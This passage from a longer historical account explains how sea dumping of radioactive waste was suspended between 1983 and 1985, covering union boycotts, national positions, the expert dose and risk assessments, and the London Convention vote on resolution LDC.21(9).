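On 25 October Jenkin told the House of Commons that no dumping would take place that year and that the waste would stay on land for the time being. He said the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supported sea disposal, but the government had not managed to persuade "certain Trades unions" of this. In the full statement (Hansard, 1983), he mentioned the London Convention only to say that it permitted the practice.

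Storing the drums was fairly easy, but finding a permanent place for waste on land was harder. In the same debate, Jenkin also announced that Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste executive, wanted to investigate two sites for intermediate-level waste: a mine at Billingham, in the north-east of England, and an old clay pit at Elstow in Bedfordshire. The MP for the Billingham area said that 35,000 people lived only 400 feet above the proposed store. Members of Jenkin's own party objected to the Bedfordshire site. The government said it needed such sites anyway, so this opposition was not strictly a result of stopping the ships. Still, any site on land would be in somebody's constituency, unlike the place at sea where Britain had dumped low-level waste for years.

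In December the government offered the TUC an independent review of the scientific evidence, led by someone "authoritative and acceptable to them" (Hansard, 1983). They settled on Fred Holliday, a marine biologist and head of Durham University. His team of four, which included the director of the Political Ecology Research Group, was to report to both the TUC and ministers. The government promised to authorise no more dumping until the team had finished (Hansard, 1984).

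The review found no evidence of harm, but advised Britain not to resume dumping until the international reviews, due to end by September 1985, were complete. The government agreed in December 1984, according to Hansard (1984). Britain was therefore suspending dumping until the experts reported, as Spain's resolution had asked, although it had never accepted any duty to do so.

The drums prepared for the 1983 operation had still not been disposed of in 1988. That year, a minister told Parliament that the government had decided not to resume dumping drummed waste at sea, and that the waste would go into a deep facility on land, which Nirex had yet to develop (Hansard, 1988).

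### The Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland

The Dutch stopped first, suspending dumping in September 1982, five months before the vote and after the summer when drums hit a Greenpeace dinghy. By then, Ringius writes, the authorities had for two years been able to load and transport the waste only because police held off protesters. A Dutch delegate later told Ringius that public protest had changed the policy at a time when the country's politics was turning greener.

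The suspension was less firm than it looked. In London in February 1983, the Dutch delegation said it intended to store waste on land but was having trouble finding suitable places, and might have to dump again that summer. It then voted against the resolution. But the Netherlands did not dump, and by 1985 it was developing disposal on land. This is the clearest example of a government giving up a practice it still considered safe, though the Dutch already had a plan for the waste, even if it was not ready.

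The Dutch decision also made dumping harder for Belgium and Switzerland. In 1982 Dutch ships had carried 7,000 tons of Belgian and Swiss waste to the Atlantic site, The Press reported. In 1983 the two countries shared a ship with Britain instead, and all three lost their transport when British seamen refused to crew it. Transport unions in Belgium and Switzerland also adopted boycotts. Switzerland, which has no coast, needed the cooperation of foreign railways and ports to get its drums to a ship.

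Switzerland probably gave up little by stopping. Its delegation had said in February that it wanted to dispose of only a small amount and would stop dumping in 1984. The boycott brought that date forward. But the Swiss government had not changed its mind about safety, and in 1985 it backed an American proposal to lift the suspension.

Belgium had more to lose, since it had dumped more than any other country by weight in 1982. It had also kept dumping despite earlier trouble, including a 1980 protest at Zeebrugge in which demonstrators damaged instruments on a dumping ship's bridge. Like Switzerland, it supported the American proposal in 1985. It is unclear how much it cost either country to keep its waste on land, or how far Belgium had got with a permanent alternative.

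### Japan

Japan had no dumping operation under way, only a plan, and in February 1981 it announced a delay. It still expected full-scale dumping to start, probably in 1987 or later.

Japan had reasons to delay dumping that had little to do with the London Convention. Japanese fishermen had threatened to block the dumping with their boats, and the government of the Northern Marianas had reportedly threatened to shut Japanese vessels out of its fishing zone. Japan also had investments in the islands and wanted to make more. Takehiko Ishihara, director of Japan's Radioactive Waste Management Center, argued that the country was too small and geologically unstable to bury waste easily. But Japan did not need to solve that problem at once, and it was studying sites for storage and disposal at home.

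The official safety assessment didn't help the government's case. Its model, as Van Dyke describes it in *Ocean Disposal of Nuclear Wastes*, treated the North Pacific as a rectangular box 12,000 kilometres long, 6,000 wide and 5 deep. Some of its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, such as that every drum would release its whole contents on reaching the bottom and that none of the radioactivity would stick to the sediment. Van Dyke still thinks that the document left out topics that the international rules required it to cover, and that its failure to convince people contributed to the plan's postponement. He had helped to write the Pacific islands' paper against dumping, so this is an opponent's assessment, but even scientists who generally supported ocean dumping criticised the document.

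Japan repeatedly changed what it promised its neighbours. Ringius describes its 1980 assurance as a promise not to dump without the consent of the Pacific nations, but officials also said that year that Japan did not need foreign approval. In August 1984, Science and Technology Agency officials reportedly admitted that they were prepared to break the assurance. After an uproar in the region, the agency said instead that Japan would dump only "with the understanding" of the Pacific nations. Early in 1985, Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone went further and told Pacific islanders that the proposal was no longer under active consideration. But that September, Japan told the London meeting that it wanted to keep the option open, though it did not then intend to dump without the region's consent.

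### How much the vote mattered

Parmentier notes that 1983 was officially the first year of the nuclear age in which nobody dumped radioactive waste at sea. The Soviet Union was still doing it in secret. Parmentier credits the boycotts for the halt, while Van Dyke credits both the British unions and the vote.

The dates favour domestic and regional pressure as the explanation. Before the parties met, Japan had postponed its plan, the Dutch had suspended theirs, and the US Congress had passed its moratorium. Switzerland was close to finishing its dumping. That leaves Britain and Belgium, and the evidence that domestic pressure stopped Britain is strong. Britain had a licence, a cargo and a specially fitted ship, and its ministers were defending the operation in Parliament five months after the vote. If the unions had been willing to move the drums, Britain would almost certainly have dumped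 them.

It is harder to say whether the unions would have refused without the vote. The seamen's worries about handling the waste would have been just as reasonable in 1979. The unions acted within weeks of the London meeting, but Greenpeace first sought their help at the same time, so we can't separate the two causes by timing. The vote probably made Greenpeace's request easier to agree to, because a union could ask Britain to wait for a scientific review that Britain itself had wanted, without having to decide whether dumping was dangerous. The TUC's motion did call on the government to comply with the resolution. The review, which the London meeting had also set up, later gave ministers a respectable reason to keep waiting.

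Cheap alternatives explain only part of the halt. The clearest cost comparison comes from the United States, where the Navy wanted to dispose of its old submarines. Ringius cites estimates of well over $100 million for burying them on land and less than $10 million for sinking them at sea. Opponents disputed the Navy's figures, which left out the cost of centuries of monitoring. The Navy still chose land burial in 1984. By then, Congress had made permits for dumping low-level waste very hard to get. Once the two-year moratorium ended, each permit would fail unless Congress approved it within 30 days.

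All these governments could wait, because low-level waste can be stored for years while officials look for somewhere to put it, and the power stations and hospitals that produce it can keep working. A government could therefore give way to protesters, a union or its neighbours without deciding to give up sea disposal for good. In 1985 Britain, Belgium, Switzerland and Japan all still wanted to keep that option.

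## What did the expert reviews find about the risk?

By 1985, three groups of scientists had reviewed the dumping in the North-East Atlantic: one for the British government and the TUC, one for the NEA, and one for the parties to the London Convention. None of them expected anyone to receive a dose near the accepted limits for members of the public. But the parties' experts also used the same kind of calculation to add up the doses to everyone on Earth over the next 10,000 years, and attributed about 1,000 cases of death or severe harm to the waste already on the seabed.

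### From a drum to a dose

Nobody could measure the harm directly. The IAEA reported in 1992 that samples of seawater, sediment and deep-sea animals from the dump sites generally contained no more radioactivity than fallout from weapons tests would explain, although some samples taken close to the packages had raised levels of caesium and plutonium. These results were reassuring about the sea at the time, but they could not rule out larger doses later, because drums take years to corrode and deep water mixes slowly with the water above it. A dose of a millionth of a sievert also cannot be distinguished from natural radiation, because natural doses vary from place to place by hundreds of times that amount.

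The reviewers therefore had to rely on models. *Deep-sea disposal*, a 1986 status report by IAEA and NEA staff members Hagen and Ruegger, describes the chain of calculations for the Atlantic site.

Modellers start with the waste package. They estimate how fast the metal corrodes, how the lining and caps break down, and how quickly each radioactive substance then escapes from the concrete or bitumen. This gives them a release rate for each substance over time.

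Next they work out where it goes. Currents carry the material along and turbulence spreads it, while some of it sticks to drifting particles or to the mud. A substance that decays within a few years never gets far from the site, but one that lasts for thousands of years can spread through the world's oceans. GESAMP, a scientific advisory group that several United Nations bodies share, recommended separate models for the water near the release and for the rest of the ocean. The simplest of them treats an ocean as a well-stirred box. If the release is steady, the concentration in the box eventually settles at

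C = R / (λV)

where R is the number of becquerels released each year, λ is the rate of decay per year and V is the volume of water. At that point, decay removes as much as the drums release.

Japan planned to dump at most 100,000 curies (3.7 PBq) a year. The box in the official Japanese assessment had a volume of 360 million cubic kilometres. One year's waste at that maximum, mixed evenly through the box, would add about a hundredth of a becquerel to each cubic metre of seawater, which already contains about 12,000 becquerels of natural radioactivity.

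That tiny number depends on even mixing, and the concentration would be much higher close to the drums. The Japanese modellers did not know exactly how the water moved, so they chose values that would raise the estimated dose. Van Dyke explains that they assumed the material would spread sideways very slowly, which keeps it concentrated, and rise very quickly, which brings it to the fish that people eat, but oceanographers think deep water mixes upwards slowly in most places.

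Once they have a concentration in the water, modellers multiply it by a concentration factor, which is the ratio between the amount of a substance in an animal and the amount in the water around it. Shellfish and fish can build up some substances to many times the level in the sea. The IAEA published a set of these factors in 1985, taken from field data where possible. The dose to someone who eats the seafood is then roughly

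dose = concentration in water × concentration factor × amount eaten per year × dose per becquerel eaten

summed over all the substances. Seafood isn't the only route. Sea spray, salt and beach sediment can also expose people, and the IAEA (1978) had already considered beaches as well as seafood in the calculations behind an earlier version of its rules.

Reviewers estimate the individual dose for the people likely to receive the most, such as those who eat a lot of seafood from the affected water. They estimate the collective dose by adding up what everybody receives. A thousand people who each receive a millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) have a collective dose of one person-sievert, and so do a million people who each receive a microsievert (a millionth).

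The IAEA ran the same kind of calculation in reverse to define high-level waste. It started from a dose limit of 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public and worked out how much of each substance could leak without exceeding that dose. It then divided that amount by an assumed 100,000 tonnes of waste a year to get a limit per kilogram. For each substance, it used whichever of two models predicted the higher concentration.

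Hagen and Ruegger report that the experts disagreed about several of the inputs, including whether the dose limit should be 1 or 5 millisieverts. Earlier calculations had assumed dumping would continue for 40,000 years, but the IAEA now preferred 1,000, which was closer to how long people might keep using nuclear power. Some experts suggested 100 to 300 years, but the models were not valid over such short periods.

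Under the resulting ceiling, 100,000 tonnes of waste at 50 million becquerels per kilogram could contain 5 PBq of alpha emitters, dozens of times what the European states dumped in a year. The IAEA was not recommending that amount.

### Three reviews, 1984–1985

Fred Holliday's team published its report for the British government and the TUC in December 1984. Hansard records that the environment secretary called it "extensive and searching". The four members worked from the existing literature and calculated that the waste already dumped would give the most exposed person at most 0.8 microsieverts a year. According to Van Dyke, that is about 0.04 percent of the average British dose from natural sources.

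The team did not calculate a collective dose, and it described the total damage to health as uncertain. It wanted a suitable programme to monitor the sea and, "as a matter of urgency", an assessment of the alternatives on land. According to Hansard, its terms of reference covered only the safety of disposal at the Atlantic site. The team advised against resuming dumping. The dose of 0.8 microsieverts was very low, but that doesn't show that the sea is the best place for the waste.

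The British government prepared a separate study of that question to find the "best practicable environmental option" for low-level and intermediate-level solid waste, meaning roughly the option that does the least damage to the environment as a whole at an acceptable cost. In April 1985 a minister said the environment department was consulting bodies including the health and agriculture ministries, the National Radiological Protection Board, the nuclear inspectors and Nirex (Hansard, 1985). At the TUC's suggestion, the department also invited Holliday's team to comment on the plans and the draft results. The department published the study in 1986. Britain later cited both this study and Holliday's report in its reply to a questionnaire on nuclear matters from the parties to the London Convention (Hansard, 1987).

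The NEA had to review the Atlantic site every five years, and it completed a review in 1985. It could draw on a research programme that had started in 1981. NEA's *Co-ordinated Research and Environmental Surveillance Programme Related to Sea Disposal* describes the programme as an effort to understand how radioactive substances move through the sea, so that safety assessments would have a better basis. Researchers measured currents at the site and across the eastern Atlantic, tracked a float in the deep water, and took cores of the seabed to see how animals stirred up the mud. They studied dummy drums on the bottom to see whether animals would colonise them. They also looked at the fishery for black scabbardfish, which boats catch as deep as 1,500 metres, because the fish were a possible direct route for radioactive substances from deep water to people.

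The NEA's reviewers used this evidence to build models specific to the site. They concluded that, on radiation protection grounds, states could continue dumping there for another five years at up to ten times the average rate of 1978–82. Everything European states had ever dumped in the North-East Atlantic equalled about nine years of dumping at that average rate, so the limit would have allowed roughly that total every year.

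The NEA had organised the joint dumping operations, so it was not neutral. But Van Dyke, who opposed the dumping, considered its 1985 review much more complete and detailed than its 1980 one. The parties' own experts relied on the 1985 review for many of their conclusions, including the collective dose, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it would be if each group had done its own modelling.

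A panel of independent scientists, the Expert Panel, prepared a draft of the parties' review early in 1985. In June, scientists nominated by the governments joined them in London as the Expanded Panel to discuss and revise it. The scientists behind the original report included Dan Beninson of Argentina, Bo Lindell of Sweden and Christopher Garrett, an oceanographer who worked in Canada. Lindell had chaired the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice on radiation most governments follow, and Beninson took over from him in 1985. Argentina, Sweden and Canada had all voted for the suspension in 1983, so it would be hard to dismiss the report as the work of the dumping states.

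The Expanded Panel estimated that past dumping in the North-East Atlantic would cause 1,000 cases of death or severe harm over the next 10,000 years, and that each further year of dumping at the average 1978–82 rate would add another 100. The Panel called these numbers small because natural radiation would cause about 2 billion such cases over the same period. It also put them below the toll from the fallout of past weapons tests.

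### The same waste as a personal risk and as a death toll

Suppose that somebody receives the highest dose that Holliday's team calculated, 0.8 microsieverts in a year. In the early 1980s the ICRP put the risk of a fatal cancer at 1.25 percent per sievert. The person's added risk from that year's dose is therefore

0.0000008 × 0.0125 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. In 1990 the ICRP raised its estimate to 5 percent per sievert, mainly because of new evidence on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that makes the risk one in 25 million. For comparison, the HPA, the agency that later advised the British government on radiation, recommended designing waste facilities on land so that nobody faces a yearly risk above one in 100,000. The risk from the drums is at least 250 times smaller. Most people would not change what they had for dinner to avoid it.

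The collective calculation starts with much smaller doses and a great many more people. In 1985 the usual figure for fatal cancers and serious inherited damage combined was about 1.65 percent per sievert. At that rate, the panel's 1,000 cases correspond to a collective dose of around 60,000 person-sieverts:

60,000 × 0.0165 ≈ 1,000

Spread over 10,000 years, this is 6 person-sieverts a year. Divided among the roughly 5 billion people then alive, it is about a billionth of a sievert per person per year, as much as natural sources deliver in 20 seconds. But by the same calculation, the waste will kill or severely harm about one person every ten years over that period.

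Both figures can be right, because a tiny risk to each of several billion people, repeated over hundreds of generations, can add up to a lot of deaths. But the death toll depends on several assumptions that people can reasonably dispute.

The most important assumption is that harm stays proportional to dose, however small the dose. Radiation protection uses this as a cautious working rule. Studies of exposed people show a clear rise in cancer at around a tenth of a sievert, which is tens of millions of times the average yearly dose in this example. Nobody could observe the effect of a billionth of a sievert, because any extra cases would be undetectable among the 200,000 a year that the panel expected from natural radiation. The ICRP itself advised in 2007 against predicting numbers of cancer deaths from trivial doses to very large populations. Someone who follows that advice would not accept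 the 1,000 cases as a forecast.

The estimate could also be too low. If the risk per sievert is about four times what the ICRP thought in 1985, the 1,000 cases become about 4,000. The count also stops after 10,000 years, when about three quarters of any plutonium-239 will remain. A higher risk per sievert wouldn't change the comparison with natural radiation, though, because it would raise both totals by the same factor. The waste would still account for about one case in every 2 million.

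The 1,000 cases look negligible beside 2 billion natural ones. But unlike the natural cases, they would result from a government's decision to dump waste when it could do something else with it. If harm rises in proportion to the amount dumped, dumping at the NEA's ceiling of ten times the earlier rate would have added 1,000 cases for every year of dumping, or 5,000 over the five years. That doesn't make the NEA's conclusion wrong by the standards it applied, since those mainly protect individuals, but a reader couldn't infer such a number from the phrase "suitable for continued dumping".

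Van Dyke welcomed the collective estimate because it let governments compare the expected harm from dumping with the harm from land disposal or from other ways of producing energy. He also thought governments should consider who would suffer the harm, a question of fairness which cannot be settled by calculating doses.

### No grounds to treat the sea differently

The best-known conclusion of the 1985 report is that there were "no scientific or technical grounds" to "treat the option of sea dumping differently from other available options", as long as governments applied the internationally accepted principles of radiation protection. Sjoblom and Linsley attribute this conclusion to the Expanded Panel, but it came from the original panel, and the larger meeting did not fully accept it.

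The panel recommended only that governments put sea dumping through the same tests as burial in a trench or a mine, so a person could agree with it and still oppose dumping. The tests are the ICRP's principles, which require that an activity do more good than harm, that doses be as low as reasonably achievable, taking social and economic factors into account, and that no individual exceed the dose limit.

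The estimated individual doses suggest that dumping would easily have met the dose limit. The requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable is harder to meet, because it involves comparing dumping with other methods to see whether any would do less harm at a reasonable cost. The panel had not made that comparison. Its conclusion therefore gave the dumping states a good argument against singling out the sea for a ban, but it didn't show that the sea was the right choice for any particular drum of waste.

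### How far to trust the models

The critics' main scientific objection was that nobody had properly tested the models against the real ocean. Davis had already made this point about the assumption of even mixing in Japan's model, and Van Dyke raised similar problems. Japanese scientists had found a current they called "intense" near the bottom, flowing south about 100 miles west of the proposed site. That is hard to reconcile with a model in which waste simply diffuses through a rectangular box.

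Research suggested that much of the waste would stick to the seabed mud near the drums, where the Japanese modellers thought it could not reach anybody. Van Dyke agreed that ignoring this effect tended to raise the estimated dose, but he thought it was still uncertain whether the waste would stay in the mud, and that the official assessment should have dealt with the question more fully. The true rates of corrosion and leakage were also uncertain, so nobody could say how much of a safety margin came from assuming an immediate release.

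The scientific groups shared many of these doubts. By Van Dyke's account, they all wanted more monitoring and baseline studies, and agreed that some of the routes by which radioactivity could reach people had not been studied. The NEA's modellers compared two of their models with a simpler one from GESAMP. No model gave consistently higher or lower results for every substance and period, so a cautious reviewer could not simply use the most pessimistic one throughout. Such comparisons help find mistakes, but models can give similar results because they share the same error. The researchers' measurements of currents, and of natural and man-made substances already spreading through the water, were a better test, though they covered only a few years of a process that would last thousands of years.

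The uncertainty matters more for some questions than for others, and the finding that no individual faced a significant danger was fairly reliable even if the details of the models were not. Holliday's estimate would have to be 1,250 times too low for the most exposed person to receive 1 millisievert a year from past dumping. Models of the deep sea can be badly wrong, but an error that large would need several serious mistakes that all lowered the estimate. Even if the estimate were 100 times too low, the dose would be below a tenth of a millisievert a year.

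The collective estimate has no margin of safety, because there is no agreed limit on the total number of deaths. An error of ten times in either direction would put the total at 100 cases or 10,000. The ICRP's 1990 revision also confirmed the islands' complaint that official estimates of the cancer risk, one of the inputs, were too low.

Later evidence did not reveal a larger danger from the Atlantic site. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that the NEA's research had shown the effects on people and marine life to be "exceedingly small" next to natural radiation, and likely to remain so (Hansard, 2002). The IAEA also prepared technical papers for IGPRAD, the panel that later took up the wider questions, including one on the risk from low doses and *Risk Comparisons Relevant to Sea Disposal of Low Level Radioactive Waste* (1993). Sjoblom and Linsley, both on the IAEA's staff, concluded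 that none of the technical evidence IGPRAD received in seven years pointed to a significant effect from dumping solid low-level waste in line with the IAEA's recommendations. Their conclusion therefore does not cover the Soviet Union's secret dumping of reactors and liquid waste.

### Land disposal and life on the seabed

Almost everyone who reviewed sea dumping, including Holliday's team, asked for a comparison with disposal on land. A group chaired by Michael Bacon of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution reviewed Japan's plan on behalf of the Pacific governments, and criticised the Japanese scientists for failing to compare dumping with the alternatives. In IMO's *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*, the parties to the London Convention also asked for an assessment of the costs and risks of disposal on land.

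The risks of sea dumping and land disposal are hard to compare because the two expose people differently. Waste in the deep sea spreads out, so it gives very small doses to a great many people. Waste in a trench or a mine mostly stays put, but if it leaks into a well it can give a much larger dose to the few families who drink from it. Depending on the site, dumping could have the lower individual dose and the higher collective dose, and which of those is worse isn't a purely scientific question. The estimates also have to cover the same waste over the same period, with equally cautious assumptions, or the comparison will mostly reflect the modellers' choices. By 1990 there had been enough attempts for the IAEA to review them in *Low Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*. In the United States, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied the methods for the energy department and the Environmental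 Protection Agency, including how to compare risks in such different surroundings.

The same resolution asked whether anyone could prove that dumping would not harm human life. If harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, no one can prove this, because any dose brings some expected harm. The same would be true of land disposal if any of the waste leaked. A government can instead ask how much harm is acceptable, but the scientists had no mandate to decide that.

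Even radiation specialists disagreed about how much of a person's permitted dose could come from sea dumping. People also receive doses from other sources, such as discharges from nuclear plants, so the ceiling for any single practice should presumably be well below the overall limit. When the IAEA was revising its rules, experts proposed ceilings ranging from 0.01 to 0.5 millisieverts a year. Hagen and Ruegger caution that the proposals may be closer than they look, since some covered all the dumping in the world and others a single site or ocean. The IAEA chose none of them, because governments had not agreed on how to set such a ceiling for any source that exposes the whole world. Holliday's figure of 0.8 microsieverts (0.0008 millisieverts) would have met even the strictest proposal.

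These calculations covered only people, and the depth that protected people did not protect animals on the seabed. According to an IAEA article, deep-sea organisms could receive high doses even when human doses stayed low, because the seabed has no impermeable barrier like those in a repository on land, and there were no generally accepted dose limits for individual animals of any species. The NEA's biologists found that life at the Atlantic site was much like life elsewhere in the North Atlantic, so damage around the drums would probably not have threatened a species found nowhere else. But without an agreed standard, the reviewers could not say how much radiation would have been too much for seabed animals.

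## How did a two-year pause become an indefinite one in 1985?

The 1983 suspension was to last until the parties received the experts' final report, which came before the Ninth Consultative Meeting in London on 23–27 September 1985. The pause would then lapse unless the parties agreed on something new. They were also due to resume discussing the ban that Kiribati and Nauru had proposed, which had been on hold for more than two years.

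In July 1985, an MP asked the British government what it would do about proposals to extend the moratorium. A minister replied, "I am not aware that any such proposal has been made" (Hansard, 1985). By September, Spain and fifteen other states were sponsoring a resolution to extend the moratorium indefinitely.

### A report that both sides could cite

The parties had argued about the review before it began. At their meeting in February 1984, a group led by Britain wanted the experts chosen by the IAEA and the International Council of Scientific Unions, which represents scientific organisations. Canada, Nauru and others wanted experts who reflected different interests and regions. Under the compromise Ringius describes, the two bodies would nominate the 22 members of the Expert Panel, and the Expanded Panel would include people from governments and from organisations such as Greenpeace. The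 United States insisted that anyone from a campaign group be an expert in a relevant field.

This gave Britain the independent scientists it wanted, but also gave the critics a chance to argue over the conclusions. Some members of the Expanded Panel wanted to state that there were no scientific or technical grounds to prohibit all radioactive dumping if states followed the agreed procedures. Others refused to accept such a categorical statement. Ringius writes that they agreed on the milder wording about treating the sea no differently from other options, but the British press reported that everyone seemed to leave with a different version of the result.

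The experts also declined to recommend for or against amending the treaty. They wrote that their report neither endorsed nor condemned dumping, because the decision could involve value judgements beyond the scientific evidence.

In September the delegations drew opposite conclusions from the report. Nauru, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Brazil and Saint Lucia said it supported their fears. Several argued that disposal on land was safer, easier to control and reversible. France found no scientific grounds in it for continuing the suspension. A representative of the scientific panel complained that some parties had ignored or distorted the findings in "unprofessional attempts to exaggerate the uncertainties".

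Alan Sielen, a member of the American delegation, later told Ringius that "you seem to be able to argue either way" from the science. Governments could do that about whether to allow dumping, but they had less room to argue about the risk itself. The panel had found the risk to individuals very low, so a government could not fairly cite the panel's report as evidence that people living near the Atlantic were in danger. But it could accept that finding and still oppose dumping. Spain and Ireland argued that the parties should also consider other things, such as whether a state had somewhere on land to put its waste.

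### A short pause or an open-ended one

The United States wanted to replace the suspension with a consultation mechanism and a short voluntary pause, and Belgium and Switzerland supported this. Spain and its co-sponsors wanted all dumping to stop until experts had carried out further studies.

Neither proposal would have been legally binding. They differed mainly in what would happen if the parties failed to agree again. After a short pause, a state could resume dumping unless its opponents won another vote, while under the Spanish text the suspension would continue.

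Consultation would have given the objecting states a hearing, which had some value for a country such as Nauru that had no place in the NEA's system. But they still could not have vetoed dumping. The European states had consulted one another under the NEA's mechanism since 1977 and had continued to dump until 1982.

Intense negotiations failed to produce a common text. Britain had hoped to avoid a vote, but the sponsors called one on their draft, and the parties adopted it unchanged as resolution LDC.21(9).

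### What had to happen before the suspension could end

The resolution, which IMO publishes in full, starts with a long list of reasons. The parties noted growing public concern, especially among people living near current or possible dump sites. They cited Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm declaration on the environment, which requires states to keep activities they control from damaging other countries or areas beyond any country's borders. They also observed that only a few states had ever dumped radioactive waste at sea and that those states had stopped since the 1983 vote. As far as most delegates knew, the resolution would not require anyone to stop a current operation.

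In its first paragraph, the parties agreed to suspend all dumping of radioactive waste and other radioactive matter. The suspension was to continue until four pieces of work were complete:

- a study by a panel of experts of the wider political, legal, economic and social aspects of dumping;
- an assessment of the options on land, with their costs and risks;
- an examination of whether anyone could prove that dumping would not harm human life or significantly damage the marine environment;
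- advice from the IAEA on several technical questions.

The parties also wanted an inventory of radioactive waste entering the sea from all sources, and procedures for deciding who was liable for damage from dumping. The suspension did not depend on either.

The economic and legal studies covered matters that dose calculations leave out. Spanish fish sales had repeatedly fallen after dumping in the Atlantic. In 1980, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a sablefish swimming near old drums off San Francisco. The Japanese market for sablefish collapsed as buyers cancelled all their orders, including those for fish caught elsewhere. Those losses were real even if nobody received a measurable dose, but a government that counts them is partly counting the effects of publicity. A successful campaign against dumping can therefore make dumping look more costly. Lawyers could ask who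 would pay for such losses, and whether a state needed anyone's permission to use an ocean that some regarded as the common heritage of mankind.

The comparison with land would fill a gap in the experts' review. The experts had also warned that social and economic factors would be hard to measure on the same scale as scientific ones, and that the social factors might outweigh the science. The sponsors copied this warning into the resolution, which helped them answer the charge that they were ignoring the experts.

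The IAEA's part of the work depended on politics, though it looked routine. The parties asked it to check whether any newly considered risks justified changing the definition of waste too radioactive to dump. They also asked for an upper limit on the dose people could receive from dumping, which governments had not been able to agree on. Their third request was for a level of radioactivity below which the treaty's rules would not apply. Opponents of dumping needed that level too, because all rock and mud is slightly radioactive and a ban without a lower limit could in principle cover ordinary harbour dredging.

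### Who had to prove what

The requirement to examine whether dumping could be proved harmless caused the most trouble. In 1983 Britain had argued that those who wanted to change the treaty had to prove dumping unsafe. Ringius writes that the 1985 resolution shifted the burden of proof to the states that wanted to dump, which would now have to show that it would do no harm. Delegations thought this was impossible to prove, and Ringius calls this part of the resolution a significant victory for the opponents of dumping.

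The test was strict. A state would have to rule out "significant" damage to the marine environment and any harm to human life, so even a very safe operation would fail if every dose of radiation carries some risk. The parties did not set the same test for repositories on land, even though they wanted to compare sea dumping with them.

Read literally, though, the requirement could be met. The parties suspended dumping until experts had examined *whether* it could be proved harmless, and did not require the answer to be yes. A report showing that such a proof was impossible would also have completed the work.

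This would not have helped a government that wanted to dump, because it would have had to ask a sceptical majority to accept a practice that, according to the new report, nobody could prove safe. The majority could always reply that some of the work was unfinished, since the resolution set no deadline and no test for when a study was complete.

In practice, the burden therefore shifted to the states that wanted to dump, even more than the wording suggests. In 1983, opponents of dumping had to win one vote to stop it and would have to win another once the experts reported. From September 1985, the states that wanted to dump had to persuade the others that the studies were finished, or win a vote to lift the suspension. They also had to get the studies done, and many of the other governments were in no hurry to finish them.

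None of this changed what a state could lawfully do, because low-level waste was still on Annex II.

### The defeated amendments and the roll call

Opponents of the open-ended text tried to change it before the final vote. The meeting rejected all three deletions Canada proposed, as well as time limits that would have ended the suspension in 1986 or 1988.

The defeat of the time limits probably mattered as much as the final vote. With a limit, governments that wanted to dump could have waited for it to expire, even if the studies were unfinished. According to Hansard (1988), the parties agreed in October 1988 that a panel of government experts would continue the studies in 1989 and 1990. A suspension that ended in 1988 would therefore have expired before the studies were complete.

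The resolution passed by 25 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Irish government gave its parliament the same totals in 1986 (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Dumping at Sea*). The table combines Ringius's list of votes with the dumping record.

| Vote | States that had dumped radioactive waste | States with no dumping on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For (25) | Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, West Germany | Australia, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Denmark, Dominican Republic, Finland, Haiti, Honduras, Iceland, Ireland, Kiribati, Mexico, Nauru, Norway, Oman, Panama, Papua New Guinea, Philippines, Saint Lucia, Spain |
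| Against (6) | France, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | Canada, South Africa |
| Abstained (7) | Belgium, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union | Argentina, Greece, Portugal |

The majority had grown since 1983, mostly because several developing countries had joined it. Of the four European states still dumping in 1982, only the Netherlands voted for the resolution. By then it was developing disposal on land, as were Finland, Sweden and West Germany, which also voted in favour.

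Spain and its co-sponsors had little reason to compromise. Only 31 states voted for or against the resolution, so the sixteen sponsors alone were a majority if they all voted for it. Even if every abstaining state had voted no, it would have passed by 25 to 13.

An amendment to the annexes would have been much harder to pass. With 38 states present, a two-thirds majority required 26 votes, one more than the resolution received. Some governments that were willing to extend a pause might not have voted for a permanent ban, and Britain and the others could have opted out of one. Article XV also required a scientific basis for the amendment, and the experts' report had made that harder to show. By asking for a broader basis for judging amendments, the sponsors kept the islands' proposal under consideration without having to meet that requirement.

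### The objections of the losing side

Britain and the United States argued that the available evidence did not support changing the Convention, and France wanted sea disposal to be available again. These were strong objections to a ban but weaker ones to the resolution, because it did not change the Convention's annexes. The American position also had support at home from the National Advisory Committee on Oceans and Atmosphere, a federal advisory body. In 1984 the committee had recommended that the United States reconsider its policy of ruling out sea disposal of low-level waste, but that disposal not start until the necessary research and monitoring were in place.

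Japan abstained. It told the meeting that, as a small country with waste to dispose of, it had to keep the sea as an option if studies showed dumping was safe.

Canada's vote against the resolution is harder to interpret, because Canada had no record of dumping and had sided with Nauru in 1984 over how to choose the experts. It tried to delete three passages, which suggests that it objected to parts of the text more than to a suspension itself.

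During the meeting, the British press reported that Britain was threatening to leave the Convention, and that the big nuclear nations would have to reconsider their position if the parties banned dumping. Ringius's account describes this after the vote, along with a press conference at which the Canadian chairman appealed for compromise. But the *Guardian* article he cites for both appeared on 25 September, two days before the paper reported the result, so the threat was probably an attempt to influence the negotiations. In its formal statement, Britain said that "such tactics" had brought some parties close to reconsidering the terms on which they took part.

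Leaving would have gained Britain very little. The resolution did not bind it, and the main obstacle to dumping was opposition from British unions. Just before the meeting, the seamen's union and the general secretary of the TUC had repeated that they would oppose any British plan to resume. The seamen wanted the waste stored above ground, in places that local communities accepted. An international federation of transport unions also supported a ban, so Britain might have struggled to find a foreign crew.

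The United States was more worried about the precedent. It warned that similar votes on other important issues would undermine the Convention and make it more political. This concern was serious because the treaty relied on states to issue their own permits and report what they dumped, and a majority could not make an unwilling government do either. The chairman similarly wrote in a later letter to all the parties that the treaty could suffer if they adopted a series of amendments that some of them could not accept.

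No party left the convention over the resolution, and a few months later Canada changed its vote to yes. When the parties met again in October 1986, some governments restated their positions but did not reopen the debate. The parties also failed to set clear terms of reference for the new studies and let each government decide whether to contribute.

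## How did the suspension become a binding ban in 1993?

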